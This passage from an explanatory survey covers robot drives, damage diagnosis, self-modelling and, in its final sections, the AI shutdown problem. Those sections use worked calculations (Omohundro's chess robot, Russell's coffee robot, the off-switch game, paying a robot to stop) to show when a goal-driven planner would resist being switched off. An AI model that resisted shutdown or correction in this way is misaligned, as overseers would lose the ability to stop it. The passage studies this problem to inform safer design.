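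Lewis and Cañamero compared three fixed values of α with one controlled by a simulated hormone. The hormone rose when a deficit began to fall, and half of the excess faded every 3.3 seconds. Each bite added 16 units, enough to raise α from its background level of 0.1 to 0.26. In the example, this would lift the motivation to drink to 50.4, just enough to keep a robot drinking once it had started. They ran each version for up to six minutes at a time, ten times in an easy arena and ten times in a harder one, where a box hid some of the balls, and food and drink were in separate areas.

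| Pleasure | Deaths, easy arena | Deaths, hard arena | Discomfort, easy arena | Discomfort, hard arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, low (0.1) | 0 | 9 | 49.8 | 65.7 |
| Fixed, medium (0.35) | 0 | 2 | 33.3 | 52.8 |
| Fixed, high (0.6) | 0 | 4 | 27.1 | 50.6 |
| Hormone | 0 | 5 | 39.7 | 61.9 |

In the hard arena, a fixed medium setting had the fewest deaths, so the hormone didn't beat the plain controller. With only ten runs each, the gap between two deaths and five could be chance, but the gap between two and nine is much harder to explain by chance.

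The high setting had the lowest average discomfort but twice as many deaths as the medium one. A robot with a high α often stops to satisfy its smaller need because a ball is in view, while its larger need gets closer to the limit. Averages can therefore be a poor guide to survival. Lewis and Cañamero allowed for this in their measure of discomfort, which uses a geometric mean:

discomfort = 100 − √((100 − hunger) × (100 − thirst))

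A robot that has died of thirst but has no hunger scores 100. A simple average of the two deficits would give it 50, which is better than the score of a living robot with both deficits at 60.

They argue that the hormone has an advantage that the death counts don't show. With a fixed α, a robot that persists longer at one resource is also more easily distracted by another. The hormone lets the robot persist without becoming more distractible, because it is high while the robot eats and low while it searches. They also didn't tune the hormone's settings, so a better version might do well. But engineers could get persistence more simply by programming the robot to keep drinking until its thirst is, say, 20 points below its hunger, much as a heater runs until a room is a little warmer than the temperature that switched it on.

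In a third experiment, the arena had six food balls and only two drink balls, and some versions of the robot got an extra burst of the hormone for eating or drinking, regardless of nutritional value. Four of the ten robots without the burst died, compared with one of those that got it for drinking and three of those that got it for eating. Extra pleasure from the scarce resource seems to help because the robot drinks more each time it finds some. Lewis and Cañamero didn't test fixed settings in this experiment, so we can't tell from it whether the hormone would work better than a fixed level.

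### A rover that flees from a drone

In the harsher situation that Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017), in *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats*, simulated, a drone chases a delivery rover to steal from it or damage it. The rover calculates a risk score from four equally weighted parts:

risk = 0.25 × distance + 0.25 × sound + 0.25 × speed + 0.25 × battery

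The first three parts depend on how the drone's distance, loudness and speed are changing, and the fourth rises as the rover's battery drains. When the score passes a threshold, the rover flees towards its destination at 1 metre per second, twice its normal speed. At higher thresholds it zigzags or heads for a refuge. The drone flies at 0.5 metres per second and captures the rover if it gets within 15 centimetres.

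The four parts of the score are not fully independent. The simulation calculates the sound as 60 divided by the distance, and the speed from two successive distances, so three quarters of the score comes from measuring distance. On a real rover, a microphone could detect a drone that the camera had missed.

Chiu and colleagues generated 150 random layouts and ran each with all three responses, with fleeing alone, and with no protection. They used a drone that never gave up and another that stopped to save its battery:

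| Drone | Outcome | All responses | Fleeing only | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Reached destination | 116 | 138 | 138 |
| Persistent | Captured | 32 | 12 | 11 |
| Cautious | Reached destination | 143 | 145 | 145 |
| Cautious | Captured | 6 | 2 | 5 |

Fleeing got the rover to its destination exactly as often as ignoring the drone. Against the persistent drone, fleeing saved the rover in 6 of the 11 layouts where it had been captured without protection, but led to its capture in 7 layouts where the unprotected rover had got through. The full set of responses did worse. The refuge sometimes lay in the direction of the drone, and the rover switched between its refuge and its destination as the risk score rose and fell, while the drone caught up.

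Chiu and colleagues also count a greater distance from the drone as a success, and by that measure fleeing often worked. Distance matters if the drone can do harm from afar, but a delivery rover's main job is to arrive. They concede that such responses should be more effective than doing nothing. They didn't test the obvious alternative of a rover that always drives at 1 metre per second. It would use more energy but need no risk score and spend less time within the drone's reach.

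### Comfort near home

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin defines emotions as the motivations that support a robot's survival by adjusting what it is already doing, without setting abstract goals. Arkin's *Moving Up the Food Chain* describes a small six-legged robot modelled on a praying mantis, with variables for hunger, fear and sex drive. It treats green objects as predators and most orange objects as prey. Fear jumps to a preset high value when a green object comes into view and returns to zero when the object is gone. In one run, the robot kept still while it could see a predator, went to its prey once the predator had gone, and then ignored the prey and approached a mate. Hunger rises with time until the robot reaches an orange object, regardless of how much charge its battery has.

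Likhachev and Arkin, in *Robotic Comfort Zones*, took a different model, the attachment of infants to their mothers. They propose that a robot's comfort should depend on its energy, temperature and damage, on sudden changes in what it senses, and on how familiar and pleasant its surroundings have been. When comfort is low, an object of attachment, such as a home base, should attract the robot more strongly. The strength of this attraction is

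A = N × α × φ(C) × D

N is the maximum strength in normal circumstances, α is the quality of care the object provides, and φ(C) grows as comfort C falls. D is zero inside a "safe zone" around the object, rises steadily across a wider "comfort zone" and stays at 1 beyond it. If the safe zone has a radius of 2 metres and the comfort zone extends another 20, D is 0.5 at 12 metres from the object. With N and α both at 1, the attraction at that distance is 0.1 for a comfortable robot whose φ(C) is 0.2, and 0.4 for an uncomfortable one whose φ(C) is 0.8. The robot adds this attraction to its other tendencies, such as wandering and avoiding obstacles.

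In three-minute simulations, a robot without the attraction wandered beyond the 20-metre comfort zone on average. A robot with the attraction stayed inside the zone on average, and explored the area near home more thoroughly as its comfort fell. A real robot behaved similarly in five-minute runs, with a potted tree as its object of attachment and a 3-metre comfort zone. It got as far as some tables at maximum comfort, but never reached the nearer chairs at maximum discomfort.

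Likhachev and Arkin set the comfort level by hand and kept it constant throughout each run, because they had not yet worked out how to calculate it from sensors. The experiments therefore show that a robot with a stronger pull towards home stays closer to home. The measurements were of distance and area explored, so they don't show whether comfort protects a robot from anything. The idea still makes sense for a rover with a charger, because staying close would shorten the trip back when something goes wrong, but a simple distance limit that shrank with the battery charge would do much the same.

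### Emotions for aircraft on Mars

In *Holarchical Systems and Emotional Holons*, Ippolito, Plice and Pisanich proposed emotional control for robots that would explore Mars from the air. Their project at NASA's Ames Research Center in California drew on biology for ideas about flight control. A Mars rover can usually stop and wait for instructions, but an aeroplane that stops will crash. Ippolito and colleagues warned that an aircraft would be lost for good if it adapted too slowly to an unexpected problem.

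They wanted an artificial "emotional nervous system" to control everything from reflexes to decisions about the mission. They hoped to copy the way emotions let animals decide quickly in uncertain conditions, but excluded humanlike states such as happiness and sadness as superfluous and probably counterproductive. Their approach assumes that emotion is a basis for rational decisions rather than opposed to them, a claim they acknowledge researchers still dispute.

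Ippolito and colleagues proposed the right test, which was whether their aircraft could measurably outperform an unemotional one with the same goals. But they acknowledge that nobody had yet shown that emotions were useful for this kind of control. In the early flight they describe, an aircraft with a two-metre wingspan used conventional methods to search for an orange tarpaulin, then dropped a small camera probe on it. NASA eventually flew the helicopter Ingenuity on Mars from 2021 to 2024, using conventional navigation software and flight plans from Earth.

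### Making the robot vulnerable

Most of these robots had needs that existed only in software. The Nao that could die of simulated thirst never ran short of anything real during its runs. Lewis and Cañamero looked after its physical needs, stopping for at least ten minutes between runs in the easy arena to recharge its battery and let its joints cool.

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, two neuroscientists at the University of Southern California, proposed giving robots real needs. They would start by making the robot vulnerable, whereas engineers usually make robots resilient by strengthening them. Its body would be made of soft materials that can tear or puncture, with sensors spread throughout. The robot would regulate its own condition and learn to connect what it sees and hears with what happens to its body. Man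 and Damasio expected such machines to work better in a wide range of environments and to have something equivalent to feelings, in line with Damasio's theory that feelings represent the state of the body.

Researchers have since tested parts of this proposal separately. *Need is All You Need* (2022), by Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven, describes a neural network that classifies pictures of digits or clothes. Its decisions alter its own learning rate, so mistakes can impair its ability to learn. When the researchers kept changing which label belonged to which picture, this network adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. This is evidence that vulnerability need not hurt performance. But the network had no body, and an engineer could also program a learning rate to rise whenever errors increase.

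Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues trained simulated agents with the homeostatic reward in *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024). The agents learned to adjust their behaviour to their internal state. The version of the reward based on the change in the drive worked best of those compared, which supports using Keramati and Gutkin's formula to train machines.

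Bai, Kim and Shepherd built a soft four-legged robot with self-healing sensors (*Autonomous self-healing optical sensors for damage intelligent soft-bodied systems*, 2022). When they punctured one of its legs, the robot detected the damage, the cuts closed, and it changed how it walked. This is close to the body Man and Damasio had in mind, although the robot did not have a general drive to stay intact.

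The engineering objection is that vulnerability is a disadvantage. Suppose a robot faces 1,000 possible collisions, and a good controller that monitors its body avoids 900 of them. If a fifth of collisions damage a soft body, the robot still suffers 20 damaging ones. If only 1 in 100 damages a hard body, the robot suffers 10 without the controller and about 1 with it. The controller helps both bodies, but the hard body is safer without it than the soft body is with it.

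Soft bodies absorb shocks, fit through gaps and are less likely to hurt people, and for some jobs these other advantages may be worth the extra damage. Weight also limits how far engineers can strengthen a spacecraft. But a robot doesn't have to be soft to have real needs, because every robot can break. Damage sensors in Curiosity's metal wheels, for example, would have let the rover respond to the tears without weakening the wheels.

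## Machines that diagnose or learn their own bodies

A robot can detect damage without a sensor on every part by predicting what its existing sensors should read if its body is intact, then looking for a fault that would explain any difference. NASA tested this method on Deep Space 1 in May 1999 with an experimental program called Remote Agent. By contrast, Curiosity's fault protection mostly compares readings with preset limits and runs responses that engineers chose beforehand.

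### How Livingstone found a fault

Remote Agent had a planner that turned goals into a schedule, an executive that carried it out, and a diagnostic program called Livingstone. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes Livingstone's model as a list of the spacecraft's parts, their connections, and the modes each part could be in. A power switch had seven modes, including on, off, stuck on, stuck off and unknown. The model was deliberately rough. It recorded which way each thruster turned the spacecraft but not how strongly, and other software reduced sensor readings to ranges such as "low" and "nominal".

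Suppose the executive orders the camera to switch off:

1. Livingstone predicts the result. The switch's position sensor should read "off", and no current should flow.
2. It compares this prediction with the readings.
3. If they differ, it searches for the likeliest combination of faults that would produce the actual readings.
4. It searches the same model for the cheapest repair that would give the executive what it asked for.
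5. The executive sends the first repair command, and Livingstone checks the result. If every repair fails, the executive puts the spacecraft on standby while the planner makes a new plan that allows for the broken part.

If the problem was too serious for this, the software waited for help from Earth, according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*.

For step 3, Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, use Bayes' rule:

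P(fault | readings) ∝ P(readings | fault) × P(fault)

Suppose each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others. If the position sensor still reads "on" and the current sensor still shows current flowing, a stuck switch explains both readings. Two broken sensors would also explain them, but the chance of that is only 1 in a million. If the position sensor reads "on" but the current sensor shows no current, the more likely diagnosis changes to a broken position sensor, because a stuck switch would require a broken current sensor as well.

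Williams and Nayak tested Livingstone on a simulated spacecraft with 80 components averaging 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 3 × 10⁴³ combinations, far too many to check one by one. When a combination contradicts a reading, Livingstone identifies which part of the combination is responsible and skips others containing that part. In seven failure scenarios, it checked between 4 and 16 diagnoses and took at most 5.5 seconds on a workstation of the time.

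A fixed table of responses can't easily take account of what else the spacecraft is doing. On Deep Space 1, the swivelling mounts of the engine and the solar panels shared an electronics board. Resetting the board could fix a communication fault in the engine mount, but it also interrupted control of the panels, so a table entry that always triggered a reset would sometimes do harm. Livingstone could also assign a part to an "unknown" mode when it failed in a way nobody had foreseen.

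The table's advantage is that engineers can review every response before launch. Bernard and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to describe how Remote Agent would behave in new situations. They kept the ordinary fault protection as a backup, and a single command could switch Remote Agent off.

### Four simulated faults and a real one

The team tested Remote Agent by feeding it false readings that looked like real hardware faults to the software (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, 1999). JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* describes the results. On 17 May, the camera appeared to be stuck on, and Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera was using. On 21 May, it reset an electronics unit that appeared to have stopped responding, then correctly attributed a fault to a sensor rather than to the device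 the sensor was monitoring.

The last simulated fault was a thruster that wouldn't fire. Livingstone could narrow the cause to a pair of valves but couldn't determine which one was stuck. A diagnosis only has to distinguish between faults that need different repairs, and here the same change of control mode would work around either stuck valve.

Remote Agent also had a real failure on the morning of 18 May. It didn't turn off the ion engine when it should have, because two parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. The team stopped the experiment with about 70 per cent of its objectives met, and achieved the rest in a six-hour test three days later. SpaceDaily's *HAL Gets Straight A's* (1999) quotes one of the developers, Nicola Muscettola, as saying this bug never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth. He also credits Remote Agent with providing a list of possible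 causes, but people worked out which was right.

Remote Agent's models covered switches, valves and even the time the planner needed to make its next plan, but not the signals between parts of the executive. The failure came from those signals, which, like the free memory on Spirit, nobody had included. The simulated faults were all of kinds that the engineers had put in the model, so the experiment is good evidence that Livingstone could diagnose expected faults in flight, but it provides little evidence about unexpected ones.

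### A robot that infers its own shape

Engineers wrote Livingstone's model by hand. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, then all at Cornell University, described a four-legged robot that worked out its own structure by moving. It had eight motorised joints, each with an angle sensor, and two tilt sensors. Its program started with no information about how the robot's parts were connected.

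The robot first makes a random movement and records how its body tilts. The program then tries to reproduce the tilt by building 15 candidate models, each a simulation of a possible body. Next it searches for the movement for which the candidates' predictions differ most. The robot makes that movement, and the program revises the candidates to fit the new data. After 16 such cycles, the program uses the most accurate candidate to find a way of walking forwards, without further physical trials.

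For example, suppose one candidate model has a full-length right leg and another has half of one. If both predict a 5-degree tilt when the left leg lifts, that movement can't show which model is more accurate. If the first predicts a 20-degree tilt when the right leg pushes down and the second predicts 8 degrees, a measured tilt of 9 degrees favours the second.

The researchers compared this method with two others that used random movements. One made all 16 movements before building any models, and the other alternated between moving and modelling. All three used a similar amount of computing. Each had 30 runs with the robot intact and 30 after it lost the lower part of one leg, leaving 9.7 centimetres.

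| Measure | Random, modelling at the end | Random, modelling throughout | Chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct layout | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| Average model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Average error in the damaged leg's length | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

The last row is the strongest result. The differences in the first row could be chance, and even the best method got the layout wrong in 17 of 30 runs. The task after the damage was easier because the program began with its best earlier model and could change only the limb lengths. It could represent a shortened leg but not, for instance, a loose joint. With the revised model, the robot found a different gait and kept moving forwards.

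The robot couldn't check its self-model against its real body. But the more the candidate models disagreed, the less accurate they tended to be (a correlation of 0.43), so the program could use their disagreement as a rough measure of the self-model's accuracy.

Bongard told Scientific American that earlier robots might have tried hundreds of thousands of movements to recover from damage. A planetary rover could not do that, he said, because "it may damage itself further or fall off a cliff".

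### Eight trials and a map

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) cut the number of attempts needed to recover by trial and error to about eight, by doing most of the computation before the damage happened.

The six-legged robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers define each gait. Before the mission, a program simulates the intact robot and sorts gaits by how much of the time each leg touches the ground, using five levels from never to always. This gives 5⁶, or 15,625, possible types. The program repeatedly makes random changes to a stored gait and keeps the result if it is the fastest of its type so far. After 40 million simulations, which took about two weeks on one computer, the resulting map of gait types contained some 13,000 gaits and their predicted speeds.

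When the robot slows down by more than a set amount, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures how far it gets in five seconds. It then corrects its predictions for similar gaits. After one trial, the correction is approximately

new prediction = old prediction + similarity × (measured speed − predicted speed)

where the last two speeds are those of the gait it tried. Similarity is 1 for that gait itself. With Cully and colleagues' settings, it is about 0.75 for a gait one step away for a single leg, and 0.06 for a gait that never uses a leg the first gait kept on the ground all the time.

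Suppose the robot has lost a leg. The map predicts 0.32 metres per second for gait A, but the robot reaches only 0.04. The prediction for gait B, one step away on the map, then drops from 0.30 to 0.09. The prediction for gait C, which doesn't use the missing leg, drops only from 0.29 to about 0.27, so the robot tries C next. The full method also gives a small bonus to gaits whose speed is uncertain. The search stops when a tested gait reaches at least 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted for any gait. If C achieves 0.25 and no prediction is above 0.27, the robot keeps C.

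Cully and colleagues ran 40 trials of the whole procedure in each of six conditions. They compared the median speed with that of a standard hand-designed gait that moves three legs at a time:

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | After adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
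| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and 8 physical trials. A robotic arm tested with 14 kinds of joint damage usually recovered in less than 30 seconds.

The standard gait was designed for six working legs, so it is a weak comparison for a damaged robot. A better comparison is a similar search that worked directly on the 36 settings, without the map. It found no gait that worked, so the map was essential.

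### Is the map a self-model?

Cully and colleagues are right that their robot needs no self-diagnosis, since it never identifies which leg is broken or why. But the map records what the robot's body can do, and the control system uses it to predict and choose, so it is a self-model in the sense used for the other robots. They themselves describe the simulator and the statistical correction as two forms of predictive model.

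The map also comes to hold some information about the damage. After the robot lost its middle left leg, many of the gaits still predicted to perform well were those that used that leg least. An engineer could infer the injury from this pattern, much as Richens and colleagues could recover an agent's beliefs from its choices, but the robot has no program for making that inference.

The map contains no description of the body that the robot could use for another purpose. Bongard's robot could use its estimate of a leg's length to work out whether it could step over a ditch. The map can't support that calculation because it stores only gaits and their speeds on flat ground. The six-legged robot can adapt its walking to a slope by running more trials, but a different kind of task would need a new map.

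### Learning the body from pictures

Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his group used cameras to teach robots their own shape. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), by Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, describes a self-model in the form of a neural network. The network takes the angles of a robot's joints and a point in space, and predicts whether the body occupies that point. A planner can use it to check whether any part of an arm would hit an obstacle. The model was accurate to about 1 per cent of the workspace, or 1 centimetre in a space a metre across, and helped the robot detect, locate and recover from damage.

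*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), also from Lipson's group, describes a robot that learns its shape and movement from video of itself. The method used clean images of the robot against a white background. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) tested it with noisy images and cluttered scenes, and added software to remove noise and separate the robot from its surroundings. Outside a laboratory, dust on the lens could otherwise look like a change in the robot's body.

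A robot can model itself without seeing itself from outside. The legged robot in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) uses a camera on its body. It predicts how a command will move it, estimates its actual movement from the images, and treats a mismatch as a sign of damage. Livingstone made the same kind of comparison with switches and currents, but this robot learned its model from experience.

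Chen and Tan warn in *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (2026) that a self-model can match pictures of a robot well and still be wrong about how the robot's joints move, so they added a few direct measurements of the tip of the robot's arm. On a real arm, their model predicted the tip's position with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated version of the standard model. In *Know Your Body* (2026), an AI model that processes pictures and text controls a robot using a partial description of the robot's body, which the model can revise. After a revision, it can reinterpret earlier experience without changing the record of what happened. For example, it can reinterpret a missed grasp after finding that the gripper is longer than it had assumed.

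The humanoid in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) distinguishes its own body from others by matching its joint readings with what it sees. Grey Walter's tortoise made no such comparison when it danced in front of the mirror. Using its self-model, the humanoid copied 50 human poses with an average error of 36 millimetres, or 2.7 per cent of its height. But the model covers only the body's shape, not its weight or balance, so the robot could not predict when it was about to fall, and the researchers had to hold it up while it copied people.

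### When a model of the body helps

*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) divides most research on damage recovery into self-modelling and direct changes to the control program. Self-modelling needs more data but can handle very large changes to the body. Direct methods do well on a clearly defined task, but often depend on the damaged robot still behaving somewhat like the simulation of the intact one. Cully's method has this limit because it can only choose from gaits that worked in simulation before the damage. If a robot lost four of its six legs, those gaits might all fail.

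An explicit self-model doesn't necessarily reduce the number of physical trials. Bongard's robot made 16 movements to update its model, twice as many as Cully's typically needed. If every movement had a 2 per cent chance of tipping the robot over a cliff, the risk of losing it would be 15 per cent after 8 movements and 28 per cent after 16. The two robots are too different for a fair comparison, and small movements on the spot may well be safer than test walks. Still, Bongard's argument is much weaker against a method that needs eight trials than against methods that need thousands.

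Trial and error is enough when a failed attempt does little harm, the robot can measure success quickly, and it needs to do only one thing well. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) sets a baseline for this approach with simulated soft robots that have no prepared map and only nine attempts to recover. Each robot's score is its result for the worse of two kinds of damage, so a good result on one can't hide a failure on the other. Any more elaborate method, including one with a self-model, should have to beat that baseline.

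In the field, even a harmless trial changes the starting conditions for the next one. A robot that has just stumbled may start its next test at a different angle, with a leg caught under it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019), a later version of Cully's approach worked without returning the robot to its starting position. The method in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) also leaves the robot where each test ends, and focuses on finding a gait that will keep working afterwards. In 108 simulated tasks with a six-legged robot, it improved the final gait after amputations, fractures and locked joints.

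Diagnosis is most valuable when a wrong repair has serious consequences. Cassini's engine had valves that could each fire only once, so the controller couldn't find the right ones by trial and error. In Williams and Nayak's example, the left engine fails, and the best repair fires exactly two of these valves to bring the right engine into use. Finding that repair requires a model of how the valves, tanks and engines connect.

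### Modelling a body without protecting it

Most of these robots had no goal of staying intact. Bongard's robot used its self-model to move forwards, and Cully's tried to walk as fast as possible. Livingstone repaired whatever the current plan needed. The executive had a safe standby state, but Livingstone would have helped keep an engine running even if the plan was wearing it out.

A method for learning about a robot's body can put that body at risk. Bongard's program looked for the movement on which its candidate models' predictions differed most. If half the models predicted that a movement would tip the robot over and the others predicted that it wouldn't, the program might choose that movement because the result would be especially informative.

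Suppose a damaged robot can predict a gait's speed and the chance that the gait will break another leg. Gait D reaches 0.25 metres per second with a 5 per cent chance of a break, and gait E reaches 0.20 with a 0.1 per cent chance. A robot that maximises speed picks D, however accurate its self-model is. If its designers instead score each gait as its speed minus twice the chance of a break, D scores 0.15 and E scores 0.198, so the robot picks E. The self-model is the same in both cases, but the robot uses it to protect its legs only when the score includes the risk of a break.

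## Self-preservation that follows from other goals, and the stop command

A robot that has to cover as much ground as possible in a month has a reason to protect its legs, even if its score doesn't penalize breaking one, because it would cover less ground with a broken leg. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would lead a capable planner to protect itself in this way, including from people who try to switch it off.

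### The chess robot and the coffee robot

Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't play once it is turned off, so it would give a very low score to any action that allows this. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his 2008 conference presentation, he predicts that such a robot would resist being turned off unless its designers were very careful. He also predicts that its goal would lead it to model itself in detail, because a careless change to its own software could spoil every later game.

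Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In Kismet and Maggie, a drive is an internal signal that grows with a deficit, which the chess robot does not need.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same point in 2016 about a robot that fetches coffee, which it can't do if it is "dead". Suppose the coffee is worth 10 points and nothing else counts. There is a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, and it could prevent this at a cost of 1 point in lost time:

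leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 10 = 8

prevent the shutdown: 10 − 1 = 9

The planner prevents a shutdown whenever the chance of the shutdown multiplied by the loss it would cause is greater than the loss from preventing it. The same calculation makes the robot look both ways before it crosses a road, an analogy that a spokesman for the research group Palisade Research gave ScienceAlert. The goal does not distinguish between a car and a person reaching for the switch.

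The result depends on three assumptions. The planner's model has to include the switch and what follows from pressing it. Shakey's model had no statement for a breakdown, and an ordinary chess program searches only positions on the board, so neither could reason this way. The robot also needs an action that affects the switch. Finally, the loss from being stopped has to be large. If a stop is only a pause that loses 1 point, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8, which is more than the 9 for interfering with it. If another robot would bring the coffee, shutdown loses no points.

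The coffee must also be the only thing that counts. With a penalty of 3 points for interfering with the switch, preventing shutdown is worth only 6. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He argues that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that survival can serve one of them without serving the goals taken together.

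Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown when shutdown is a final state, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *SurvAIval*. But designers don't pick goals at random. Thorstad criticises a later theorem that treats every goal consistent with a robot's training as equally likely, because it implies that an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have learned nothing about whether to steal an albino garden snake.

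### How a built-in drive differs

A built-in drive protects the quantities its designers chose, such as charge or temperature, even when the robot has no task, while self-preservation that follows from other goals protects only what the current plan depends on.

The two also respond differently to an off switch. A robot with only a drive to recharge has no particular reason to resist shutdown, because shutdown doesn't drain the battery. A planner with an unfinished task does have a reason, because shutdown would keep it from finishing. So the recharging robot may be easier to turn off, even though it seems more like an animal.

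A robot that protects itself only to achieve another goal has no reason to continue once that goal is complete, or if its destruction would serve the goal better than its survival. A drive, by contrast, yields when the deficit behind it disappears or a stronger motive outweighs it.

A drive is a number with a weight in the program, so designers can find it and put a ceiling on it, as Maggie's designers did. Derived self-preservation is not in any one place, because it comes from the goal, the planner and the model of the world together. If the robot writes out its plans, designers may notice a step that protects the switch, but a trained neural network may never write out a plan. To limit derived self-preservation, designers have to change the goal, the model or the available actions.

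This gives some support to McDermott's preference for a built-in standing order to avoid damage that a direct order can override. But giving a robot that standing order doesn't remove the self-preservation that follows from its other goals. Each errand still gives the robot a reason to stay on, so the direct order has to suspend the errands as well as the standing order.

### Asimov's Third Law

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov ranked self-protection below obedience in his three laws of robotics, which The New World's *Everyday philosophy* dates to 1942. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or to allow one to come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey orders that don't conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence, as long as this doesn't conflict with the other two. An order to shut down therefore outranks the robot's survival.

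In Asimov's story "Runaround", from the same year, a robot's laws are weighed against each other instead of strictly ranked. On Mercury, a man casually orders an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Its makers have strengthened its Third Law to protect their investment, so it circles the pool at the distance where the order and the danger balance. Its self-preservation drive competes with its task, much as the grid robot's need to recharge does, and leaves it useless.

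A strict ranking has a gap too. A robot that is off can't prevent harm to anyone, so one that plans ahead and takes the inaction clause literally has a First Law reason to refuse a shutdown order. This derived self-preservation outranks obedience, even though Asimov ranked built-in self-protection last. The blog Conscious Entities points out that the clause has no limit on its scope, so the robot would probably ignore its owner and go to help in the nearest famine.

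### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would gain by leaving its off switch enabled. The robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the person, where U may be negative, while switching off is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | Result if the person would allow the action | Result if the person would press the switch |
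|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |

Suppose the robot is about to throw away a stack of paper on a desk. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the paper is rubbish, in which case throwing it away is worth 10, and a 40 per cent chance that it is somebody's notes, in which case throwing it away is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, and the person knows what the paper is, it gets 10 if the paper is rubbish and 0 if it is notes, for an expected value of 6.

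Waiting is better than acting at once because the person's decision gives the robot information it lacks. A lightning strike would give it no such information. If lightning had a 40 per cent chance of disabling the robot whatever the paper was, waiting for it would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 expected from acting at once. Such a robot therefore has a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from a well-informed person.

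The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes or the robot is nearly certain. In the table, the person makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time in the last column:

| Robot's confidence that the paper is rubbish | Act at once | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure its action is right does better by acting without asking. With equal stakes on both sides, it should wait only if it expects to be wrong more often than the person is. A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting, even if the person's judgement is perfect, and it does worse by waiting if there is any chance that the person will press stop by mistake.

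Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic kind of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. The chance that the person allows the action is

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, the person allows an action worth 10 about 88 per cent of the time, but one worth 1 only 55 per cent. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², it gains by waiting when

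σ² × S > |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. When the robot is certain, σ is zero, and so is the left side. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of error.

Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Designers also can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because then it can't tell which actions are worth proposing, and this problem gets worse the more options it has.

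The off-switch game doesn't help with Russell's coffee robot if its only goal is to fetch coffee, because the robot learns nothing it can use when someone presses the switch. For the game to help, the robot has to treat its instructions as evidence about what someone wants, and building a robot that reliably does this is most of the problem.

### Paying a robot to stop

A simpler idea is to give the coffee robot points for being shut down. With 8 points, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, which beats the 9 for preventing the shutdown. But with 12 points, the robot does best by switching itself off immediately. If the coffee becomes worth 30, 8 points is too few, because leaving the switch alone is worth 25.6 and preventing the shutdown is worth 29. The designer would therefore have to adjust the reward to the value of each task.

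Thornley (2024) proves a general version of this difficulty in *The shutdown problem*. Agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the button press, even when this sets back their other goals. One condition is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

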